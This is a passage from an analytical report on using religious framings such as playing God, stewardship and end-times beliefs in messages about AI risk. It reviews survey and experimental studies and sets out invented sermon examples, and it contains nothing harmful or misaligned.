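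Secular critics also use religious vocabulary, though they tend to change the complaint. RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) describes companies as heading towards a "god-like AI". The word "ready" in the title shifts the question from whether companies should be allowed to play God to whether they are competent to do so. One can also object to a few executives planning everyone else's future without believing in God. Newport criticises executives who talk about governments paying everyone an income once AI has automated all work. He calls this hubris, "a new Tower of Babel built out of GPUs", the chips that run AI.

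### What the playing-God studies found

The main evidence on how people react to the idea of playing God comes from Waytz and Young (2019), in *Aversion to playing God and moral condemnation of technology and science*. They ran a series of studies with American adults recruited online. They did not ask about chatbots or superintelligence, and their closest question to AI was about armed drones.

The research began with 19 scientific procedures, including human cloning and genetic tests for desirable traits in an unborn baby. One group of 82 people rated how far each procedure involved playing God, and another 82 rated how morally acceptable it was. Because the groups were separate, nobody could adjust one answer to fit the other. The average ratings had a correlation of −0.50, so procedures that seemed more like playing God tended to seem less acceptable.

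Squaring the correlation shows that the two measures share 25% of their variation (0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25). Other things account for the remaining three-quarters of the differences in acceptability. The correlation is also imprecise because it comes from only 19 procedures, and its 95% range runs from about −0.06 to −0.78.

Next, 365 people rated four practices on both questions.

| Practice | Correlation between "playing God" and moral acceptability | Shared variance |
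|---|---|---|
| Genetically modified organisms, including food | −0.45 | 20% |
| Vaccinating children | −0.43 | 18% |
| Drones that fire missiles autonomously | −0.25 | 6% |
| Technologies that contribute to climate change | −0.17 | 3% |

These figures show that people who saw vaccination as playing God were more likely to condemn it, but they don't show that most people condemned vaccines.

#### The scale and the money

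Waytz and Young then built a scale to measure how much a person dislikes playing God in general. People rate their agreement with seven statements from 1 to 6, and their score is the average. In paraphrase, the statements are:

- It bothers me when people try to take on God's role.
- Playing God is morally wrong.
- People should leave control of some situations to a higher power.
- People should be free to intervene in everything, even where God plays a part (agreeing with this lowers the score).
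- God should decide matters of life and death.
- A non-human authority should govern some areas of life.
- Some things are beyond human influence.

Four of the seven statements mention God, so an atheist who strongly opposes tampering with nature could still get a low score. The sixth statement is dated, because someone who wanted an AI system to run the government could fully agree with it.

Among 304 people, those who scored higher on dislike of playing God wanted to give less money to the National Science Foundation, the US agency that pays for much basic research. The standardized coefficient, which can be read like a correlation here, was −0.30, or 9% shared variance. High scorers did not want to give less to agencies such as the Department of Labor, and they wanted to give more to the Department of Defense, although religion and politics also affected that result. This is discouraging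 for a speaker who hopes to turn dislike of playing God into opposition to military AI.

The links were weaker when real money was involved. In one study, 275 people could keep a 30-cent bonus or give some of it to stem cell research or a charity against gun violence. More than half kept all of it. People with higher scores gave less to stem cell research, but the coefficient was −0.13, which corresponds to less than 2% shared variance. Leaving out 11 unusually large donors would also have changed whether the results were statistically significant.

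Another 306 people divided 30 cents between two organisations that fight vitamin A deficiency. One promoted golden rice, a genetically modified crop. The researchers told participants that golden rice was the better solution and that Nobel laureates endorsed it, but people with higher scores still gave relatively more to the other organisation (the coefficient was again −0.13).

#### Believers and non-believers

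Religiosity did not explain these links, which generally remained when Waytz and Young controlled for religiosity, belief in God and politics. In the survey of four practices, people who were more religious were no more likely to see the practices as playing God. The golden rice result is less clear because it was no longer statistically significant with all three controls. Waytz and Young argue that religiosity and politics still can't explain it, since neither was related to how people divided the money.

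A speaker can therefore use the idea of playing God with a mixed audience, perhaps replacing God with nature. Aversion to playing God may also help explain the difference between more and less devout people, since it was the candidate explanation closest to what *God or the Machine?* concluded about religious unease with AI. Waytz and Young did not compare religions, but they note that Lutherans, for example, may see some interventions as carrying out God's will, and that Muslim traditions differ over whether people may take on divine traits.

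#### New methods and old examples

Waytz and Young also tested whether people object to playing God mainly when a practice is new. They told 494 people about an established scientific practice with known risks and a new one that reduced those risks. Participants rated the new practice as slightly more like playing God (3.36 against 3.09 on a seven-point scale) and slightly less acceptable (5.08 against 5.26).

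A study of 903 people found the same pattern for science but not for law. People saw a new way of sentencing drug offenders as more acceptable than the old way and no more like playing God. An AI system that sentences offenders belongs to both fields, so people's reactions may depend on whether they see it as a scientific advance or a court reform.

In the last experiment, people wrote about a time when they had played God, when someone they knew had done so, or when they had made a meal. They then rated the 19 procedures described earlier. The average acceptability was 4.06 and 4.04 in the two playing-God groups and 3.82 in the cooking group. Remembering a case of playing God therefore made people less critical of science, by about a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale.

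This finding ought to worry anyone planning a sermon that lists earlier examples of human overreach, but the effect may depend on the examples. Participants wrote about personal memories, such as sparing insects in the garden, giving birth or running a small business, rather than stories like the Tower of Babel. Their examples could make playing God seem harmless. The researchers excluded 147 of the 890 people recruited because they said they couldn't complete the writing task. This happened much more often in the playing-God groups, although a check suggested that the imbalance did not produce the result.

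Waytz and Young say this experiment supports the view that aversion to playing God affects moral judgement. But it shows only that a reminder can soften people's judgement. None of the studies tested whether people condemn a technology more after being told that it is playing God, which is the effect a preacher would want. People may also dislike a technology first and call it playing God afterwards.

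### Why the charge does not pick out dangerous technology

The vaccine and golden rice results are a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the hubris message to warn about AI risk. Childhood vaccines save lives, yet playing God and condemnation shared about three times as much variance for vaccines as for drones that fire missiles on their own. People may have had so many other reasons to object to the drones that playing God hardly mattered. But the feeling that something is playing God is still poor evidence that it is dangerous. A speaker who relies on that feeling may attract people who also refuse vaccines and alienate doctors in the congregation.

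Similar evidence exists about AI itself. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 589 Americans about 100 things people might do with or to AI. Each person saw 12 of these and ticked any qualities that applied: risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural, or likely to reduce accountability. They then rated how acceptable each was from 1 to 7.

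The researchers could predict 91.4% of the variation in average acceptability across the 100 uses from the share of people who ticked each quality. They could predict 69.6% from risk and benefit alone, so people evidently judge AI by more than its likely results. Unnaturalness was one of the qualities that improved the prediction. When 10 percentage points more people called a use unnatural, its average acceptability was about 0.26 points lower for uses by organisations and 0.16 points lower for personal uses, other qualities being equal.

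The 91.4% figure is for averages, and a model can't predict one churchgoer's opinion nearly that well. Some people may also have ticked "unnatural" because they disliked a use. When Eriksson and colleagues removed this influence by giving equal weight to people who accepted a use and people who rejected it, the five qualities predicted 46.6% of the variation.

Perceived unnaturalness was only weakly correlated with perceived risk (0.18, or 3% shared variance). Letting an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons seemed unnatural to 62% of people and risky to 94%. A business making its employees treat AI systems as courteously as human colleagues seemed unnatural to 65% but risky to only 6%. Only about 70 people rated each use, so the small difference between 62% and 65% is not meaningful.

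Seeing something as unnatural is somewhat different from seeing it as playing God. In a pilot study by Waytz and Young, people thought that airline bosses who conspired to fix prices were playing God but not tampering with nature, and that drivers whose cars gave off carbon monoxide were tampering with nature but not playing God. Neither idea, though, helps people tell an AI that could do great harm from one that merely seems strange.

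### Opponents who would not change their minds

The third step of the hubris argument holds only if people object to AI whatever its results, and some already do. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports surveys of representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Between 6% and 44% of participants opposed AI outright, depending on the use. Most of these opponents gave answers that suggested a moral conviction. They said that they would still object if the benefits outweighed the harms, that a little of it was as wrong as a lot, and that it was wrong for everyone.

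Since "most" means more than half, firm moral opponents would make up at least 22% of the population for a use that 44% of people oppose, but could make up as little as 3% for a use that 6% oppose. An earlier version of the research found that most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for only three of the four uses it covered: AI art, AI companionship and legal AI.

People's attitudes to the different uses of AI were also correlated closely enough that the researchers treated them as one general moral attitude. But opponents usually gave practical reasons, so a churchgoer who complains about a chatbot's mistakes may still object after they are fixed.

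The attitude also predicted behaviour. The researchers invited participants back 75 or 573 days later for a task in which using AI would help them. People who had moralized AI one standard deviation more in the earlier survey used it 42% less. Because the survey came first, people could not have invented their moral views to excuse how they behaved in the task, but the result doesn't prove that moral conviction kept them away from AI.

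Such people might be steady allies for a campaign against superintelligence, because a promise of economic growth would be unlikely to win them over. But they object to AI in general, including uses that pose no risk of catastrophe, so they might reject a law that banned only the most dangerous systems, or refuse a tool that helped researchers find security flaws. There may also be too few of them. In Verasight's *Most Americans land in the middle on whether AI is moral*, a survey of 1,000 Americans in early 2025, 36% leaned towards calling AI immoral, 25% leaned towards moral, and 39% chose neither.

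The researchers have argued about whether moral opposition to AI is good. In the announcement of a June 2026 talk for Heterodox Academy, an association of academics, Michael Inzlicht argued that moralizing AI makes people ignore evidence and treat an open question as settled. Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello granted in an essay that rejecting AI on principle could be reasonable, then asked whether it is, given what people know about AI.

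Inzlicht's point is strongest for loss of control, because how likely it is and whether a given safety method works are questions of fact. A listener who has stopped looking at evidence will miss bad news about AI as well as good. His point is weaker for a product such as an AI companion. A person may know exactly what it does and still think it wrong to sell a machine as a friend, and more data on its benefits need not change their mind.

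### The theological dispute over the phrase

Some Catholics reject the idea that making a powerful technology is playing God. Our Sunday Visitor's *Technology results in 'playing God' if it denies reality* begins with a conversation in which someone accused AI developers of playing God and everyone nodded. The writer, a father of seven whose first child was born by emergency caesarean, thought they had agreed too quickly. He argues that old cemeteries have headstones with half a dozen children from a single family, and hardly anyone describes the use of vaccines and sewers to end such deaths as playing God.

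The objection rests on Catholic worship and teaching as well as on useful inventions. People breed and harvest the wheat and grapes that God gives and turn them into the bread and wine that a priest offers at Mass, so human skill is part of Catholic worship. The Second Vatican Council taught in *Gaudium et Spes* that Christians do not see human achievements as a challenge to God's power. The Vatican has also weighed the risks and benefits of gene therapy, which many Catholics expect it to condemn outright, and has definitively ruled out only forms that involve other wrongs, such as in vitro fertilisation.

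This undermines the second step of the strict argument, since "AI is extremely powerful" is no longer enough to show that anyone has crossed a limit. An essay in Our Sunday Visitor still warns against playing God, but applies the charge to people's relationship with technology. It quotes the Catholic philosopher Joseph Vukov, who says playing God means "occupying a role we cannot fill". It also cites Pope Benedict XVI's warning that people can come to see technology as a freedom without limits.

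One way to use this reply is to accuse AI developers of bad motives, and some developers have given grounds for it. The Adventist Church's *God, Humanity and AI* mentions the engineer Anthony Levandowski, who founded a church to worship superintelligence, and quotes the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson as saying "We will create God in our own image." But most people who work on AI have said nothing like this, and a listener who knows one of them may find the accusation unfair. Motives are also a bad guide to danger, because an engineer who only wants to cure her mother's disease could still build a system that nobody can stop.

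The other way is to base the charge on control. Waytz and Young take their general definition of playing God from the science writer Philip Ball, who describes people taking on powers "beyond our station or our ability to control". The "or" joins two different complaints. A power could be beyond our station even if we controlled it perfectly, and we could fail to control a power that was perfectly proper for us to have. With Vukov's idea of a role that people can't fill, a speaker could argue:

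1. Whoever makes something more capable than any human being takes on the role of governing what it does.
2. Nobody yet knows how to govern such a thing.
3. So whoever builds it now is taking on a role that they can't fill.

This version doesn't condemn vaccines, because doctors can test a vaccine and withdraw it if it does harm. It fits the request for a ban until the work is safe, and it moves the dispute to the second step, where evidence matters. The signers of the evangelical letter to President Trump made much the same claim. The Hugging Face breach gives it some support, though the models involved were far from superintelligent.

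In return, the speaker gives up the claim that building superintelligence is wrong whatever comes of it. If researchers learned to control it, the charge would lapse, and a company can always say that it already has. Some audiences may miss the simpler message. An invented example keeps some of its language:

> God can govern everything he makes, but we can't, and the people building these machines admit it. They should learn to control what they have before they build something greater.

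Nobody seems to have tested whether this moves people as much as a plain accusation of playing God. It could also backfire, like other appeals to human weakness, if listeners decide a machine would govern better than they do.

### Will the message wear out?

People may stop seeing AI as playing God once they are used to it. Waytz and Young found that people were more likely to see new science as playing God than established science, and that remembering an earlier case made them more tolerant. An AI company could use both findings by presenting its next model as the latest in a long line of familiar inventions.

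Eriksson and colleagues found that people with more general experience of AI accepted more of its uses, with a correlation of 0.22, or about 5% shared variance. People who had experience of a particular use also tended to see it as less unnatural, less risky and more beneficial. On average, changes in how people saw the five qualities could account for 44% of the link between experience and acceptance. But people choose much of their contact with AI, and those who already found it unnatural probably avoided it. The link was stronger for personal uses (typical correlation 0.34) than for uses by organisations (0.21). People have less choice about whether an organisation uses AI on them, so self-selection may explain part of the stronger link for personal uses.

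Older technologies suggest that the message can last a long time. Vaccination is more than two centuries old, and people had been eating genetically modified food for over 20 years when Waytz and Young published their results. Yet these two practices showed the strongest link between being seen as playing God and being condemned. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* similarly found that people's moral views of AI still predicted their behaviour in a task up to 19 months after the survey. Familiarity may therefore reduce the number of people who object without doing much to soften the views of those who still do.

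AI also keeps changing, so people who get used to a chatbot that drafts emails may still be shocked by a system that runs a laboratory on its own. How much of their old unease returns could depend on whether they see that system as a new kind of power or as a better chatbot. If a speaker has spent years calling every chatbot a Tower of Babel, and most of the congregation now uses one, the speaker will have a harder time persuading them that the next system is different.

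## Stewardship messages and belief in the end times

A speaker who doesn't want to accuse anyone of playing God can appeal to stewardship instead. The argument is that people look after God's property and have no right to gamble with all of it. If superintelligence built now might escape human control, building it is such a gamble, so people should wait. Most churchgoers will accept this argument up to the claim about superintelligence.

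### Two duties in Genesis

In Genesis 1:28, God tells the first people to fill the earth, subdue it and rule over the animals. *Eco-anxiety, Psychology, and Theological Beliefs About Creation Among Clergy and Lay People* recounts how the historian Lynn White blamed literal readings of this command for what he called the "ecologic crisis". Christians who talk about stewardship usually answer him with Genesis 2:15, where the man's job is to work the garden and keep it, and they conclude that people should rule the earth by tending it.

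But stewardship involves developing creation as well as preserving it. In paragraph 111 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo treats innovation as a way of sharing in God's work of creation. A Catholic engineer could cite that paragraph as a reason to build AI, much as some evangelicals argue that Christians should help develop it.

Jesus's parable of the talents, in Matthew 25, seems to favour people who build new technology. A master leaves money with three servants. Two of them trade with it and double it, and he praises them. The third buries his share to keep it safe, and the master throws him out. The head of an AI company could compare delaying a cure for cancer to burying the money.

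A cautious speaker can reply that some losses cannot be repaired. Suppose a deal has a 90% chance of doubling an estate and a 10% chance of destroying it. On average, the estate ends up 1.8 times as large (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0). A man might take that deal with his own money, but a manager would be reckless to take it with his employer's only estate without asking, despite the good average.

This reply applies only to irreversible harms. A company can withdraw a biased hiring program, so stewardship gives little reason to forbid one in advance. It is a much better reason to hold back a system that its makers might be unable to switch off. Stewardship therefore supports a narrow request, such as a ban on superintelligence until the work is safe, better than general hostility to AI. It provides no way to weigh that danger against the deaths of people waiting for a cure.

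"Let us be good stewards of AI" is a weak way to put the message, because most listeners will take it as advice about using chatbots responsibly. It is clearer to name what is at risk. An invented example:

> God has trusted us with this world and everyone in it. We may build new things, but we may not risk all of it on a machine that nobody knows how to stop.

### Stewardship and climate change

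Nobody appears to have tested a stewardship message about AI. The closest experiments are about climate change, where churches have used the idea for decades.

Psychologists Faith Shin and Jesse Preston gave 588 people one of three articles, according to the University of Illinois' *Study: Messages of stewardship affect Christians' attitudes about climate change*. Two cited Bible passages, one to argue that people must care for the earth (stewardship) and the other that they may use it as they like (dominion). The third was on an unrelated subject. People who read the stewardship article showed more moral concern about climate change than those who read the unrelated one. The dominion article did not produce a comparable drop in concern. In a second experiment, with 498 people, quotations from Pope Francis produced a similar increase.

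With about 196 people in each group, a difference has to reach roughly 0.2 standard deviations to be statistically significant (1.96 × √(2 ÷ 196)). If worry about AI had a standard deviation of 25 on a scale from 0 to 100, that would be 5 points. Such an effect would be useful to a campaign, but few people in a congregation would notice it in themselves. Participants answered the questions immediately after reading, so the experiment can't show whether the effect lasted. The online sample was also not nationally representative, according to Pacific Standard's *How to Convince Christians to Take Action on Climate Change*.

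Goldberg, Gustafson and colleagues (2019) used better samples for part of *A Social Identity Approach to Engaging Christians in the Issue of Climate Change*. In two nationally representative surveys, with 2,544 people in all, Christians named "protecting God's creation" as a top reason for wanting to reduce global warming. The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,620 people, the second a preregistered replication of the first, to test a message that presented protecting the environment as a moral and religious matter. The message strengthened Christians' environmental beliefs, apparently partly by changing what readers thought other Christians cared about.

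If so, a stewardship message works partly by telling people that their own group is already concerned. A speaker on climate change can point to a long list of Christian organisations, while a speaker on AI has a shorter list and should probably mention it.

#### A duty that nearly everyone accepts

Belief in stewardship may do little by itself to make people see climate change as a serious problem. *How Religion Intersects With Americans' Views on the Environment* (Alper, 2022) reported Pew's April 2022 survey of 10,156 adults. According to Good Faith Media's *Political Affiliation More Influential Than Religion on Environmental Views* (2022), 92% of highly religious Americans agreed that God gave humans a duty to protect and care for the earth, but only 42% called climate change an extremely or very serious problem. So at least half of highly religious Americans accept the duty without seeing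 climate change as that serious.

Religious Americans seem to disagree with climate campaigners more about the facts than about the duty to care for the earth. In NCSE's *New poll on religion and climate change*, 39% of the highly religious, 50% of the moderately religious and 70% of the least religious think human activity is warming the earth. Political party explains much of this gap. Alper told Axios in *Religious Americans worried about climate change are diverse* (2022) that the main driver of opinion on climate change is "political party, not religion".

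*Divine Attribution* reached a similar conclusion from a 2012 survey by the Public Religion Research Institute. The influence of religious beliefs on climate attitudes depended on what people believed about the environmental problem itself. An experiment within the survey found that belief in dominion over nature was unstable, although earlier research had treated it as the most important religious influence. The paper called those earlier findings "not wrong, but overstated".

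A sermon about AI that argues God expects people to look after the world will therefore mostly tell the congregation what it already thinks. The speaker would do better to explain why experts believe an AI system could escape control. Republicans and Democrats were about equally concerned about AI in 2025, so a churchgoer is less likely to dismiss a warning about AI as the other party's cause than a warning about climate change, at least until the parties take opposite sides on AI.

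### Moral reframing in favour of AI

One of the best-known successes of moral reframing also involved climate change. In 2013 the social scientists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer found that American conservatives cared less about the environment than liberals did, but that an appeal to purity, which stressed contamination and filth, largely closed the gap. Two years later they applied the same approach to health insurance and found that conservatives were more willing to support universal coverage when the argument was that it would mean fewer infected people than when it was that everyone deserves to be healthy.

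Castelo and Ward (2021), in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, tried this method to make conservatives more comfortable with AI. They first found that, among 400 Americans recruited online, more socially conservative people were less comfortable with AI that diagnoses diseases or drives cars. The links were small, with standardized coefficients of −0.13 and −0.19 after controlling for age, gender, income and education. Conservatives also saw these uses as riskier, which seemed to account for their discomfort.

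Everyone in that survey first read that AI might become more intelligent than humans, develop its own goals and start to hurt people. They then rated how risky it is to rely on AI in general, and conservatives did not clearly differ from liberals (0.08, which could easily be chance). In a further study of 27 specific tasks, however, conservatism predicted distrust of AI for consequential work, such as flying a plane, but not for recommending music or judging jokes.

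Castelo and Ward then gave 400 people a 200-word argument for using AI in healthcare. The purity version said that AI would reduce the number of diseased and infected people, and the fairness version said that it would give people fairer access to good care. After the researchers removed people who rushed through the survey, conservatives' average support was 6.76 with the purity argument and 6.51 with the fairness argument. Only about 54 conservatives took part in this comparison, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Liberals supported AI less after the purity argument (7.07) than after the fairness argument (7.90).

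The researchers interpreted the liberals' result to mean that the purity argument lowered their support. But nobody read a neutral text, so the fairness argument could just as well have raised it. Either way, a frame chosen for one half of an audience can be less persuasive to the other half, which is a problem for anyone speaking to a politically mixed church.

The final experiment included 200 people who called themselves conservative. Half read a conservative text that added appeals to tradition and loyalty to the appeal to purity, saying that innovation is the American way and that patriots have a duty to keep Americans healthy. The other half read a liberal text about fairness and care. Among the 188 people whose answers the researchers kept, average support was 6.23 after the conservative text and 6.26 after the liberal one, a difference of 0.01 standard deviations.

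With 188 people, the margin of error is about ±0.29 standard deviations (1.96 × √(2 ÷ 94)), so the experiment rules out a large effect but not an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which is about the smallest that Shin and Preston could have detected for stewardship and climate change.

Castelo and Ward suggested that the texts might have worked better coming from trusted conservatives than from university researchers. Conservatives disliked these uses of AI because they seemed risky, and the texts may also have failed because appealing to patriotism doesn't address that concern. If so, it should be easier to persuade conservatives with a warning about AI, because they already believe the risk is real. But the experiment can't confirm this, since it didn't test a warning or an appeal to God.

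Both sides can use moral reframing. A company that wants churches to welcome its products could write its own stewardship message, starting with the parable of the talents and following it with paragraph 111.

### Who expects the end times

Many believers think about the future in terms that secular speakers on AI rarely consider. In Christian teaching, the end times are the period of turmoil before Jesus returns. Pew Research Center's *About four-in-ten U.S. adults believe humanity is 'living in the end times'* reported that 39% of U.S. adults thought this period had already begun.

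| Group | Living in the end times | Jesus will definitely or probably return in my lifetime | The world will get worse before he returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historically Black Protestant | 76% | 22% | 27% |
| Evangelical Protestant | 63% | 21% | 44% |
| Catholic | 27% | 7% | 15% |
| All adults | 39% | 10% | 20% |

The last column matches premillennialism, the doctrine that conditions will decline to a low point before Christ returns. Only 3% of Americans hold the opposite view, that he will return after a period of improving peace and prosperity. Someone who expects decline may readily believe a forecast of an AI disaster and, for the same reason, doubt that anyone can prevent it.

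In the first two columns, 63% of evangelicals think they are living in the end times, but 21% think Jesus will probably return while they are alive. At least 42% therefore hold the first belief without the second. Half of all evangelicals say they aren't sure about the timing. Most evangelicals who think they are living in the end times therefore don't expect the end by a particular date, and a speaker shouldn't assume they have stopped planning for their grandchildren.

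The belief that we are living in the end times is most common among the people most likely to be in church. The Baptist Paper's *Study shows 2 in 5 Americans agree we are living in the end times* puts it at 67% among Americans who pray daily, attend services at least weekly and call religion very important, compared with 16% among the least religious. It also reports a 2020 Lifeway survey in which nine in ten pastors of evangelical and historically Black churches saw at least some current events as matching the signs Jesus gave.

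### AI in the Book of Revelation

Some pastors now count AI among the signs of the end times. Higgins reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that Joseph Hutchinson, the South Carolina pastor whose congregation kept asking about AI, opened his sermon with the Book of Revelation and argued that AI would have a part in those events. "AI wants to be God," he told a church of about 150 people.

A preacher warning about AI can draw on the thirteenth chapter of Revelation, which describes an image that comes to life, speaks and has people killed for refusing to worship it, and a mark without which nobody can buy or sell. A congregation that knows the chapter may find a talking machine with access to bank accounts alarming even without hearing warnings from AI researchers.

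Hutchinson's explanation of the sermon's appeal should worry those researchers. He told Higgins that as more people predict doom, more others conclude that "the preacher must have been right". For these listeners, a warning from an AI company confirms the prophecy. It won't necessarily lead them to write to Congress, because people don't usually campaign to prevent something they believe has been prophesied.

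Reading AI through Revelation can even turn people against efforts to control it. Denison Forum's *Is AI a tool for the Antichrist?* discusses lectures by the technology investor Peter Thiel, who claims that the Antichrist, Christ's final enemy, will use fears about nuclear war, climate change and AI to offer security in exchange for devotion. In his account, people would then submit to a totalitarian world government. Anyone persuaded by Thiel would see a treaty to slow down AI as a bigger danger than AI. A speaker who asks such an audience to support international controls should expect this objection and explain who would hold the power and how voters could take it back. Asking for American safety tests instead would avoid much of the problem.

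### Fatalism or urgency

Belief in the end times could make people care less about catastrophic risks for two different reasons, and they don't apply equally to AI.

In 2013 the political scientists David Barker and David Bearce found that Americans who believed in the Second Coming were less likely than others to support action on global warming. They argued that people who expect the world to end have less reason to make sacrifices now for benefits that come much later. Pew's figures are consistent with this argument but don't establish cause. Beliefnet reported them in a garbled sentence, but they appear to show that 51% of people who believed in the end times and 62% of those who did not saw climate change as extremely or very serious.

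The argument that belief in the end times makes future benefits less valuable is much weaker for AI than for climate change. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance each year that Christ will return. They would value a benefit 50 years away at about 61% of what it would otherwise be worth, because that is the chance (0.99⁵⁰) that he won't have returned by then, and a benefit five years away at about 95%. Climate policies pay off over many decades, whereas many warnings about AI concern the next few years.

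The other reason is that people who believe God controls how the world ends may feel that they can't cause the end and needn't prevent it. *Eco-anxiety, Psychology, and Theological Beliefs* treats this sense of divine control as the belief that tends to lower environmental concern, and cites Barker and Bearce among others. This reasoning applies just as well to AI, however soon the danger might come.

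The best test is *Belief in Divine (Versus Human) Control of Earth Affects Perceived Threat of Climate Change* (2024). In a national survey of 5,321 people, those who agreed more strongly that "God would not allow humans to destroy the Earth" were less concerned about climate change, after controlling for religion and politics. A preregistered experiment with 3,333 people then tested whether the belief could cause this lower concern. Some participants read a fictitious article reporting that religious scholars agreed that God, not humanity, controls the earth's future. Others read a version in which the scholars agreed that humanity is in control, and a control group read nothing.

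People who had read that God was in control were less likely to call climate change a major problem or to want new policies than people who had read that humans were in control. They were also less likely to take a small action, asking for information from the government's weather and ocean agency. The groups were large enough to detect a difference of about 0.08 standard deviations, so the effects could be statistically significant and still small.

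*Telling Americans God is In Control of Earth's Future Saps Their Concern About Climate Change*, the researchers' own account, reports that the article about human control had a stronger influence than the article about God, so the title stresses the weaker of the two effects. The finding is encouraging but awkward for a speaker, because few pastors could tell a congregation that humans, and not God, control the future.

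Belief in divine control may also weaken the link between concern and action. *Religiosity Moderates the Link between Environmental Beliefs and Pro-Environmental Support* found that people's environmental beliefs had less bearing on their support for action if they believed in a controlling God. If the same is true of AI, a sermon could frighten people without leading them to act, and it would still look successful in a poll about worry.

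#### What end-of-the-world beliefs predict

The opposite prediction is that people who think the end is close will take threats more seriously. Billet, White and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, found evidence for both predictions, depending on the belief. They surveyed 1,409 American Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelicals, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people. They asked how near the end is, whether humans will cause it, whether God or another supernatural force will, how much personal influence people have over it, and whether it will be good or bad.

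Each participant then considered one of five kinds of global risk, chosen at random. The technological kind included unregulated AI. Petrova (2026) reports in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans and predict responses to existential hazards* that people who thought the end was near saw the risks as more severe and were more willing to support extreme action against them. People who thought God would bring about the end were less willing to support such action. These patterns remained after controls for conservatism and religious fundamentalism.

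An evangelical can easily hold both beliefs, and evangelicals scored high on belief that the end will have divine causes. They also tended to see the end as good. That view went with more tolerance of risk but also with more support for extreme action, a combination Billet and colleagues found puzzling. So we can't predict how an evangelical will respond to a warning just from their belief in the end times.

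The study offers even less evidence about evangelicals and AI. If the groups were equal in size, only about 280 people considered technological risks, and about 47 of them were evangelicals. The extreme actions included martial law and spending a huge part of the national budget. A believer might reject martial law because they value liberty and still want companies to test their systems before release.

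Members of historically Black Protestant churches are the most likely to believe in the end times, yet Axios reported that highly religious Americans who aren't concerned about climate change are 79% white and only 9% Black. This is another reason to doubt that the belief makes people passive. Party probably matters more than belief in the end times. *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity* cites a study of mostly evangelical undergraduates who saw the apocalypse more as a chance for renewal than as destruction, but it calls the evidence on such beliefs and climate attitudes mixed.

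### Theological replies to fatalism

Christian teaching contains its own arguments against giving up, so a speaker doesn't have to talk anyone out of believing in the end times. In Matthew 24:36, Jesus says that nobody knows the day or hour of his return. A person who can't know whether the end will come next year or in a thousand years has to plan for both. A few verses later, Jesus praises the servant whose master returns to find him at work, and condemns the one who misbehaves because the master seems to be late. On this view, stewards will have to account for their work when Christ returns.

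Another reply is that many Christians believe God has fixed the day each of them will die, yet they still see a doctor and look both ways before crossing the road. They assume that God works through such precautions. It would be odd for them to think differently about precautions that protect everyone.

Someone who is certain that God will never let humans destroy the earth can still accept most of a warning about AI. That belief would rule out extinction, but plagues and wars have killed tens of millions of people without ending the world. A speaker addressing this audience should therefore talk about mass death, or about a disaster that people can't undo for generations. Warnings of a "permanent" loss of control will also sound wrong to people who expect Christ to overthrow every earthly power. An appeal to the billions of people who might live over the next million years will mean little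 to someone who doubts the world will last that long.

Seventh-day Adventists show that people can expect Christ's return and still see AI as an urgent concern. The word "Adventist" refers to that expectation, yet a commentary the church published in November 2025 said that AI gave religion "a grave responsibility" and warned readers not to assume that technology experts had the bigger risks under control.

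These replies refute the claim that action is pointless, but they don't show which action is right. A Christian who wants to be found at work when Christ returns could campaign for a slowdown, join an AI company's safety team or evangelise, and many evangelicals would put evangelism first.

### Testing the messages on AI

An experiment on AI would have to measure participants' beliefs about the end times before they read a message, because the message could change their answers. It would need separate questions about how soon they expect the end, whether they think God or humans will cause it, and whether they think God would let people bring about a disaster short of the end.

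The most useful message to test would be one that a pastor could actually preach. The climate experiment set God's control against human control, while most churches teach that God rules and that people are still responsible. An invented version for AI:

> God holds the future, and he will ask us what we did with our part of it. Nobody yet knows how to control the machines these companies want to build.

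Researchers could compare this message with one that mentions only God's control, one that makes the stewardship case for developing AI, and a neutral one. All four should contain the same facts about AI.

An experiment can distinguish fatalism from urgency only if it measures action separately from fear. Participants should rate how likely they think a loss of control is, how worried they are, and whether they support a specific policy. They should also get a chance to act, such as by asking for information or signing a letter to Congress. If believers in the end times became more worried but no more willing to sign, that would be fatalism, and a survey that measured only worry would miss it. Asking the same people again a month later would show whether any effects had lasted.

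A study would need about 780 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations between two messages. To test whether the effect differs by 0.2 standard deviations between people who believe in the end times and people who don't, it would need about 3,100, even if the two groups were equally large. The number is higher because each group's effect has its own margin of error.

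## Who delivers the message: popes, pastors and politicians

Listeners respond to the speaker as well as to the argument. To separate the two, a researcher would show everyone the same sentence about AI and tell random groups that different people had written it. Suppose 60% of evangelicals agreed with the sentence when it had no name on it, 52% when they thought the pope had written it, and 66% when they thought a pastor had. Naming the pope would have lowered agreement by 8 percentage points, and naming a pastor would have raised it by 6.

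Nobody seems to have published an experiment like this on AI. Pollsters have tested quotations without names and asked what people think of the speakers, but they haven't tested quotations with the speakers' names attached.

### Quotations without names

*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,200 Americans by the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank. Respondents read five quotations about AI in random order, with the speakers' names removed.

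| Speaker (hidden from respondents) | What the quotation claims | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must make moral judgement part of their work | 60% |
| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | AI harms working people and puts a rich elite in power | 44% |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | AI will speed up science and greatly improve life | 38% |
| David Sacks, investor and White House adviser on AI | The US must cut red tape and build more AI infrastructure | 35% |
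| Marc Andreessen, technology investor | AI may be civilisation's best creation, and developing it is a moral duty | 32% |

The pope's 16-point lead over Hawley doesn't show that religious language persuades people, because his quotation doesn't mention God and an atheist could agree with all of it. In the quotation, which comes from a November 2025 message to AI developers, he asks for systems that reflect "justice, solidarity, and a genuine reverence for life".

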